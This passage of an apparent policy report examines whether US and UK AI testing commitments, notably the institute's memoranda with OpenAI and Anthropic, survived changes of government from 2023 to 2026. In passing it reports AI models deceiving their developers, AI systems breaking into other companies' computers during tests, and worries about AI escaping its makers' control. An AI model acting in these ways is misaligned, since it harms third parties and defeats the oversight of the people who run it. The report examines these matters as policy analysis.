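*Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2019) covers about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, when other states had left, and especially when the most powerful member had left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) cites the same study for the finding that democracies withdraw more often than non-democracies. This is compatible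 with the results on alliances, because a country can leave organizations often without doing so mainly after elections. The finding about the most powerful member raises the possibility that a change of government in the United States weakens AI commitments in countries whose own governments have not changed.

### Treaties and executive agreements

Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, comes closest to asking whether a promise lasts longer when its form is harder to approve. The United States makes both treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and executive agreements. Congress approves some executive agreements by simple majority, usually in advance through a broad statute, and the president makes others alone. International law treats both treaties and executive agreements as binding, so the study compares two binding forms.

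Nyarko followed 7,966 treaties and executive agreements in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list, from 1982 to 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after adjusting for the subject, the partner country, the president and divided government. Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort needed to get a treaty through the Senate. A president who makes that effort signals a serious commitment, so foreign partners can trust the promise more. On this account, treaties may last longer partly because the promises were already serious, rather than because the Senate procedure made them durable.

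Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko treats every agreement that leaves the list as a failure, when many were supposed to end. The United States made four short agreements to sell surplus farm produce to Taiwan in about a decade, and the trade continued from one to the next. All four included cotton, but tobacco and tallow dropped out of some of the later ones, and the total value rose and fell. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement had a fixed term because countries whose production was growing would not accept permanent export quotas, so a permanent agreement might never have started. Governments renegotiated the quotas three times over the next two decades, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

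In Koremenos's random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 involved the United States. Among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term. That could explain at least part of Nyarko's result even if the two kinds of agreement were equally serious. Koremenos adds that an indefinite treaty may last because it requires so little, and puts many of the human rights treaties the United States has ratified in this class.

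The objection is strong for AI because the subject is among the least predictable, and a testing agreement from 2024 may cover the wrong dangers by 2026. Counting texts doesn't show whether a government has updated a promise or abandoned it.

### Investment treaties and who signed them

Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, are useful for this question because there are thousands of them and governments often end or replace them. McWard and Park (2024), in *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper?*, studied 54 developing democracies from 1975 to 2020. They expected a treaty to last longer if the leader who signed it had to satisfy sceptical legislators, because the leader would have to negotiate better terms. Better terms should lead to fewer expensive disputes with investors and less reason to replace the treaty.

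The sceptics a right-wing leader faces are mostly in the opposing party, so the leader has to satisfy them under divided government. A left-wing leader's sceptics are in the leader's own party, so unified government is the harder case. McWard and Park's estimates are consistent with this. They imply that treaties right-wing leaders signed under divided government had a hazard about a third lower than those they signed under unified government. For left-wing leaders, the hazard was about a third higher under divided government.

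This working paper measures who governed when a country signed, so it does not test what happens when a new party takes office. It also counts a treaty as terminated whether or not another replaced it. McWard and Park expect that terminated treaties are usually replaced, which would fit the prediction that governments rewrite commitments more often than they drop them, but they did not measure this. If they are right about the mechanism, AI commitments would last longer when an administration lets likely opponents shape them.

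Huikuri and Shim count 176 cases between 1995 and 2021 in which one country ended an investment treaty on its own. India accounts for 75, Ecuador for 25 and Indonesia for 21, together more than two-thirds of the total. An average exit rate across all countries would describe neither these three nor the many that never left. The survival of AI commitments may be just as uneven, since so many of them depend on one country.

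Binding treaties can also continue to apply after they are terminated. McWard and Park note that when Bolivia ended its investment treaty with the United States in 2012, the terms continued to protect existing investments for another ten years. A typical memorandum has no similar provision.

### Selection: when form follows expected lifespan

Koremenos's criticism of Nyarko illustrates a selection problem. Governments choose the form of a deal partly by how long they expect it to last, which distorts any comparison of survival rates.

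A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 100 deals, 50 have support from both parties and a 2% chance of ending each year, while 50 have support from only one party and a 10% chance. Officials turn 40 of the bipartisan deals and 10 of the one-party deals into treaties, and make the rest memoranda. After eight years, about 77% of the treaties survive, against 51% of the memoranda. Legal form has no effect in this example, but a researcher might conclude from these rates that treaties are much more durable.

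There is evidence that governments anticipate later political change when they design agreements. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties and interviewed negotiators. Some treaties allow a country to leave at any time, while others bind it for decades. Democracies that export capital want to bind their partners but know that their own voters may later want new regulations. They accepted easier exits when the partner was also a democracy, and longer commitments when it was an autocracy that they trusted less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect broken promises to be costly, so they design alliances they expect to keep. Democratic alliances may therefore be stable partly because leaders avoid promises that a successor would break.

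Researchers can adjust for subject, partner and party, but not easily for what negotiators privately expected. The ideal comparison would be between similar deals whose form depended on something unrelated to their prospects. The American testing agreements of 2024 partly meet this condition. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to submit their models to the government, so officials had few binding alternatives to a memorandum. But the lack of a law may itself have reflected weak political support for testing. In that case, the agreements' fragility would have had little to do with their non-binding form.

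### The missing records of non-binding agreements

Nobody appears to have published a survival study of non-binding agreements as a class. Perhaps the nearest substitute is *Paths towards Coalition Defection*, which covers 51 leaders from 29 democracies that joined the United States in Iraq through an ad hoc coalition rather than a formal alliance. Upcoming elections and changes of leader, which earlier research had emphasized as reasons for withdrawal, did not account for most of the cases. Keeping troops in a war is far more demanding than sharing test results, so the comparison with AI is loose. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that informal commitments end mainly because a new leader takes office.

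A study of how long agreements survive needs a list of every agreement made, including those that ended quietly. No such list existed for American non-binding agreements. The executive branch had not collected them centrally, and it did not systematically report them to Congress or publish them. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway had to build two databases, which together contain more than three thousand agreements.

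Congress partly closed this gap in December 2022 with a law that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report certain non-binding agreements to Congress every month and later publish them. The law covers an agreement with a foreign party, such as a government, an international organization or a company, if it could significantly affect American foreign policy or if a leading member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. A memorandum between the US testing centre and its British counterpart might therefore qualify, but the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic do not, because both companies are American.

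## The United States testing body and its agreements with AI companies, 2023 to 2026

No law required the Commerce Department to publish its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, so evidence of how they fared under a new president has to come from press releases, letters from members of Congress and news reports. These sources are good for names, dates and directors but poor for what the testers did. The case is still the most direct test available of whether non-binding commitments survive a change of party. A Democratic administration set up the testing office and signed the agreements. Less than five months after the signing, both passed to a Republican president who had campaigned on cancelling his predecessor's AI order.

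### The institute and its first agreements

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out work assigned by President Biden's October 2023 executive order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It put the institute inside NIST, which sets measurement standards and does not regulate companies. The institute could develop tests and write guidance, but it couldn't make a company submit a model for testing.

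The institute's strategic vision followed in May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute wanted to advance that science, spread good practice, and support the institutions that coordinate the work. The vision also named practical obstacles, including a lack of standard metrics for frontier models and immature methods for testing them.

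Under the August 2024 memoranda, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute new models to test, and the institute agreed to give them feedback with help from its British counterpart. NIST described joint research "across a range of risk areas" without listing them. The government got an early look at new models without passing a law. The companies got free testing from specialists, some of whom could presumably draw on government knowledge of weapons, and a good relationship with an office that might one day advise a regulator.

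The arrangement soon produced public results. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, describing what the testers had tried and what they had found.

### A new president, then a new name

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the institute lost its original mandate but stayed open, because the Commerce Department could keep it going on its own authority. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes "significant changes" at the start of Trump's term and an expectation that the institute would turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also mentions departures but gives no dates or numbers.

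On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the institute's stated aims in 2024 with the new tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while keeping systems secure |
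| Risks | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Companies | Access to models, joint research, feedback | Voluntary agreements, testing, joint research |
| Foreign AI | Not among the three goals | Adversaries' capabilities, hidden backdoors, foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation, secure American dominance of standards |

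The statement uses the word "safety" only in the centre's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security, but the mission he gave the centre was also largely about national security. The word "demonstrable" may matter most in practice, because a model that can help someone attack a computer network presents a demonstrable risk, while it is less clear that a model's tendency to deceive its own developers would count. The list includes covert behaviour only as something to look for in adversaries' systems.

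However, comparing mission statements can exaggerate the change. The 2024 goals were broad enough to cover almost any testing programme, and the centre could already do most of the work Lutnick assigned to it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* noted that the centre would still develop guidance and run tests, now in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. On the four tests, the body had survived in the same agency under a new name, and nobody had announced any change to the memoranda. It was not yet clear whether the companies would keep cooperating.

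NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that CAISI had worked with both companies and the British institute to find security faults in the companies' systems. Both companies published posts describing what they had fixed as a result. NIST credited Trump's AI Action Plan, a policy programme from July 2025, with giving CAISI this job, but also wrote that CAISI had been helping American developers "for the last year", a period that began under Biden, when the memoranda were a few weeks old. The Commerce Department evidently treated the work as a single programme that had continued through the change of government.

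This is fairly strong evidence on conduct, because both companies described specific fixes instead of just praising the relationship. It is weaker evidence on work, because finding security faults was only one part of what the 2024 memoranda covered, and the announcement does not mention tests for any other kind of risk.

### The rewritten agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating companies to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these built on the earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" and that they "reflect updated MOUs".

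At some point in the first sixteen months of Trump's second term, the parties replaced the original 2024 agreements with versions that suited the new government, while keeping the relationship. This is a clear example of a pattern suggested by theories of soft law, in which successor governments rewrite commitments more often than they formally leave them. The change was easy to miss because the Commerce Department disclosed it in a subordinate clause of an announcement about three other companies.

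The 2026 agreements appear to go further than their predecessors in some ways. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do when not trained or filtered to refuse. Evaluators from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that the Biden administration had set up in November 2024. The agreements also allowed for testing in classified environments, whereas in June 2025 Lutnick had given CAISI only unclassified evaluations to lead.

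CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that the programme was active, but NIST did not say when the count started, how many evaluations took place before a model's release, or which companies' models were tested. Without a figure for the end of 2024, outsiders cannot tell whether testing sped up or slowed down after the inauguration.

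Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no sign that the removal ended the agreements, but the public had never seen their text, and the official description was now harder to find.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

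The White House had meanwhile begun to design its own testing scheme. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the scheme, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of conflict inside the White House before he signed a weaker version on 2 June, without the usual ceremony.

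BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences between the drafts. The government's early access to models fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to be consulted. The Next Web describes the review in the abandoned draft as mandatory, while IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes submission as voluntary in both versions.

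The text of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
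3. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together select those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Some reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe the government's 30-day window as running up to public release, but the order places it earlier, before the trusted partners get the model. Under another clause, the section cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

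The order does not name CAISI and mentions its parent agency only once, as the channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary. Four weeks earlier, Commerce had described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but under the order the NSA would decide which models mattered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". That may be a fair description of the White House's own involvement, but it overlooks the centre's 40 or so evaluations, which perhaps shows how little attention the centre's work had attracted.

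The administration finished the framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, adds that the tests measure hacking ability and that the official would not immediately say how the government would report results or which metrics it would use.

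The secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers and companies don't want rivals to read about unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified process but objects to how the order divides responsibility. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation suggests two changes that would keep the benchmark secret. Federally funded research centres, which already have government contracts and secure facilities, would check the assessments, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

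### Silence, turnover and a third name

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In a letter to two senior White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited that report and referred to an instruction to stop publishing findings from tests of frontier models (Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let publication resume where possible. He argued mostly on grounds of competitiveness, saying that open findings help American researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

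The instruction was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted the plan and asked why such findings no longer appeared (Khanna 2026). The same administration ordered publication and stopped it within thirteen months, so a change of party can't be the reason.

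Some publication continued. In July the American and British institutes released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reporting that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. In November the centre released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could otherwise do. But the centre seems to have stopped regularly publishing its own evaluations, which had been the easiest way for outsiders to judge whether the testing was any good.

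The centre's leadership was also changing. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

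The centre also had little funding. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Transformer puts the 2026 total nearer $15 million, because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The loan accounts for the difference between the two ratios. By either measure, the United States was spending far less than Britain on testing the leading AI companies' models, although most of those companies are American.

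In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's authorized budget to $20 million, the most that House procedure allowed, and require a study of whether it should leave NIST. A broader draft would have authorized $100 million. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't necessarily require anyone to act on its findings.

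The centre's third name came from President Trump's new term for artificial intelligence. At the end of September he said he would officially rename it "superintelligence", while backing self-regulation by the industry (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). Departments then adopted the wording. A State Department cable extended it to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but preserved existing legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 name change, this one does not seem to have changed the centre's tasks.

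A change in who supervised the staff mattered more. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

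### Did the core work survive?

| Date | Text | Body | Work | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No announced change | Renamed, still in NIST | Security testing continues | OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate and fix faults |
| May 2026 | 2024 memoranda rewritten, three companies added | Same office, new director | More than 40 evaluations completed | Companies supply models, often without safeguards |
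| July 2026 | Terms unpublished, web description removed | Acting director | Testing continues, most publication stops | Cooperation continues, according to unnamed sources |
| November 2026 | Terms still unpublished | Renamed again, staff report informally to the White House | New draft guidance, few public evaluations | No recent public evidence |

Observers disagreed from the start about what the 2025 change meant for the centre. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson called the change a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) agreed that the administration was keeping its commitment to AI standards but thought the emphasis was moving from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's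 language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to uphold security standards that would not limit innovators.

Carson's reading has held up well for the technical work. Companies continued to provide models, the number of agreements grew, and in July 2026 two sources told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as they had since the Biden years. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was still the head of AI safety. The administration probably would not have kept such people, or arranged for them to test models with their safeguards removed, if it had wanted only the appearance of a testing programme.

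But testing is of limited use if nobody has to act on the results. Transformer concluded that the centre had been sidelined and had only a peripheral role in the government's decisions that summer to restrict Anthropic's newest models through export controls and to delay an OpenAI release. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The companies' safety reports on these models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found little, or the companies may not have published what it found.

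The centre's independence is harder to judge, partly because it never had much in law. It has always been part of a department whose secretary the president appoints, and Kelly came to the institute from Biden's White House. Its independence rested on the White House's habit of mostly leaving technical staff alone to run tests and publish reports. Critics told the Associated Press that officials closer to the president might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A centre that briefs the president directly may affect more decisions than one that posts reports on a website, but if it stops posting them, nobody outside can check whether politics has changed the findings.

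The centre has also moved some way towards termination as Lewis's study of agencies defines it, which requires changes of name, function and location. Its name has changed twice and its function has narrowed. Its location had not changed by November, since it was still formally part of NIST, although its leaders were starting to work elsewhere.

Most of the centre's losses came late. In the first year after the change of party, it lost its old name, some staff and part of its remit. In 2026 it lost regular publication, stable leadership and its distance from the White House, under an administration that had already accepted it and given it a mission. A study that checked on commitments one year after each election would have recorded this one as a success.

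### Why a hostile administration went back to testing

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the June order a "full circle" completed in 17 months. This overstates both how far the government moved away from testing and how far it has returned. The Commerce Department had gone on testing throughout. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, while Trump's relies on companies to volunteer. JURIST reports that officials stressed this difference, contrasting Biden's "top-down" approach with working alongside industry. Why Commerce kept the programme in 2025 and why the White House wanted one of its own in 2026 are therefore separate questions.

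The Trump administration's decision to keep the centre is fairly easy to explain without assuming that it felt bound by Biden's agreements. The centre cost only about $10 million a year, and its skills suited the new government's priorities. Staff who could measure whether an American model might help build a weapon could also look for backdoors in Chinese models, and they did. The companies wanted the testing to continue, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The administration therefore benefited more from keeping the centre than its campaign rhetoric implied.

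In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Within two months the administration had signed three more testing agreements and settled on a 30-day review after debating a 90-day one. Its order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity and set a 60-day deadline for a framework. In late July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests, and the framework was ready within days. It was already due around then, so the incidents explain the attention it received better than they explain its timing.

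A change of party can't explain these shifts, because the same president was in office throughout. The White House's position changed more between April and August 2026 than the Commerce Department's had between Biden's last day and September 2025. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects the pattern to continue. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until capabilities increase and something frightens or hurts people, and that interest in strengthening the centre might then suddenly grow.

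The president's party still helps explain the form of the response. The administration avoided the word "safety", insisted that participation was voluntary, gave the main decisions to the NSA, and removed a director at least partly because of where he used to work. A Democratic president faced with the same models would probably also have expanded testing for hacking ability. That president might have done it through the existing institute and published more of the results, though neither guess can be checked.

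Commitments to test for risks that matter to security agencies survived best. Cybersecurity gained new agreements, a classified benchmark and the president's attention. In the summer of 2026, reports raised a different worry, that AI systems were escaping their makers' control. Trump responded in September by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. A promise to test for a danger survives more easily when the new government already fears that danger. This makes the commitments less durable than the signatories of 2024 presumably wanted, because officials' fears change.

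### What the unpublished agreements leave open

Much of this assessment could change if the five agreements became public. The announcements do not state whether companies have promised to submit every major model or may choose which ones to send, what counts as "major", or how long before release the testers get access. "Pre-deployment access" could mean an obligation to provide a model four weeks before release or an option to provide one the night before, and only the first would leave time to fix much.

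The most frustrating gap in the public record is what changed when the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda were renegotiated. If the new versions only replaced the institute's name and added classified facilities, the 2024 commitments survived in substance. If they dropped joint research on risks outside national security, an important part of the original promise ended without an announcement. The phrase "renegotiated to reflect CAISI's directives" could describe either change. Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked for the changes, and the companies may have welcomed a narrower remit.

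The effect of the testing is just as hard to judge. It had some effect, since the September 2025 posts describe faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed. There is no public record of a company delaying a release because of the centre's findings or refusing a request for access, but under confidential agreements either could have happened without becoming public. The public record also can't settle the objection that companies promise only what they would have done anyway, because a company that wanted free security testing would have behaved the same way.

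The relationship between the agreements and the August framework is unclear. Reuters reports that the centre plays a role in the framework, and Transformer heard in July that the role would be "crucial". Neither report establishes whether a company that shares a covered model with the NSA must also share it with the centre, or whether the framework has replaced the memoranda for the most capable models.

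## The British institute, other national institutes and the summit declarations

Britain is the closest comparison with the United States. Both governments set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and Britain's Conservatives lost power the following July. Labour, which replaced them, was much friendlier to AI safety commitments than Trump, and had promised to go further than the Conservatives by introducing binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. A commitment that suits the new government should survive, and the British institute survived the election unchanged. It changed seven months later, after the government in Washington had changed as well.

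### The British institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government built the institute from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started with £100 million. At the Bletchley Park summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognized that it was important to bring governments and developers together. No law required the companies to let the institute test their models, so it depended on their goodwill, as its American counterpart did.

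Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes an early remit that covered both security risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a superintelligent AI, and risks to society, such as misinformation and bias. Labour at first kept the institute's name and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, and the joint tests with the Americans went ahead.

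On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had never done much work on bias.

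Ten days later Kyle told Parliament more or less that in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He argued that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He presented the criminal misuse team as new and promised that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download. He also kept one of the founding concerns and told MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people misusing them. Kyle (2025) put the change slightly differently in a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that it "brings us into line with public expectations" of such a body, which suggests that something was changing after all.

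The institute did lose a secondary part of its work programme. Meyer points out that Sunak's government had asked it to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Meyer that the government had previously promised to tackle such harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear who would do so.

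Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. That was a reasonable reading of the press release, whose examples all involve people misusing AI, but Kyle soon contradicted it in a statement to Parliament. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried that the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory could lead to superficial checks that cleared models for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had just announced such a partnership, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, in the same press release as the renaming. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models.

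The institute has not lacked money. American reporters' comparisons with the US centre in 2026 imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government did not specify the institute's share. Adam Beaumont was interim director in late 2025, and Henry de Zoete was director a year later. The institute has kept publishing, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and an *Engineering Playbook* for people who run evaluations.

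Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 without a change of governing party, and his arrival seems to have brought the institute closer to the centre of government. On 29 November de Zoete and the research director, Nate Burnikell, warned him by letter that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day. Five months earlier, the White House had reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing its findings. The British letter is about control, the subject Meyer feared the institute had dropped along with the word "safety".

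### Did Washington cause the new name?

Kyle's announcement came 25 days after Trump's inauguration, much closer to it than to Labour's election win. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the joint statement at a summit in Paris. Meyer reads the new name as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

The wording is better evidence for this than the dates are. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance insisted that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", and the new administration was hostile to anything resembling a diversity programme. That same week Kyle, the British minister, volunteered that his testers would not look at free speech or bias. His appeal to public expectations is a weak domestic explanation for that statement.

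There are also good reasons to doubt that Kyle renamed the British institute to please Washington. The United States did not rename its own institute until June 2025, so he was not copying an American decision. His government had published a plan for AI-led growth in January and wanted a safety policy that would fit it. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start, which was mostly true. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also gave more attention to dangers from the models themselves than he would have needed to if his only aim had been to please Washington.

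American politics probably explains the date and the disclaimer about bias, but much less of the research programme. By changing the name and dropping one topic, Britain could reduce friction with its most important ally while giving up little. This resembles the finding that states are more likely to leave an international organization once its most powerful member has left. Britain did not leave an organization, but an American election seems to have affected its institute more than a British one did. Anyone assessing a commitment's durability therefore has to consider elections in other countries too, at least when the commitment depends on American companies.

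### The UK–US memorandum

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes. Donelan told MPs that it would help keep the promises governments had made at Bletchley (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)). Within ten months both countries had new governing parties, so the memorandum is an unusually demanding test of whether such commitments survive a change of government.

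Neither new government cancelled it. On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The table compares the two agreements, using the UK government's official summary of the first, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), and the passage on the two institutes from the full text of the second, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

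| | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Shared objectives on AI safety" | "Secure AI innovation" |
| Testing | Shared methods, at least one joint test of a public model | Best practices in measurement and standards |
| Research | Joint technical research on safety | Better understanding of the most advanced models |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
| Information | Sharing across all the institutes' activities, within the law | Not mentioned |
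| Other countries | Similar partnerships, international standards for safety testing | Not mentioned |

The White House announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership (White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025)). "Refocuses" is fair, because the institutes come last in a list of eight areas for AI cooperation, after exports and space exploration, and the deal drops the joint test, the one promise that an outsider could easily have checked. But a clause in the new memorandum leaves existing agreements between the two governments unaffected, so the 2024 text seems to remain in place alongside it. The British government's website labels the summary as a publication of the Sunak government, but the label only shows when the summary was published.

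The new text takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, and the Trump administration paused it in December 2025. British officials attributed the pause to American demands for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) mentions digital regulation and food standards. The pause came without a change of government on either side. Tying the modest promise on AI testing to a large deal exposed it to a dispute over other trade issues, although the link might have been expected to protect it by giving each side more to lose by leaving.

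The pause does not seem to have stopped the institutes from working together. A week after the signing, NIST had described their continuing work in almost the same words as the deal. In July 2026, seven months after the pause, they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Technical staff in both countries gain from comparing results and lose little by it, so according to theories of soft law, this kind of cooperation should last. It has now continued through two changes of party, two changes of name and the suspension of the most recent text covering it. How much information the institutes still share, compared with 2024, is not public.

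### Canada, Japan and South Korea

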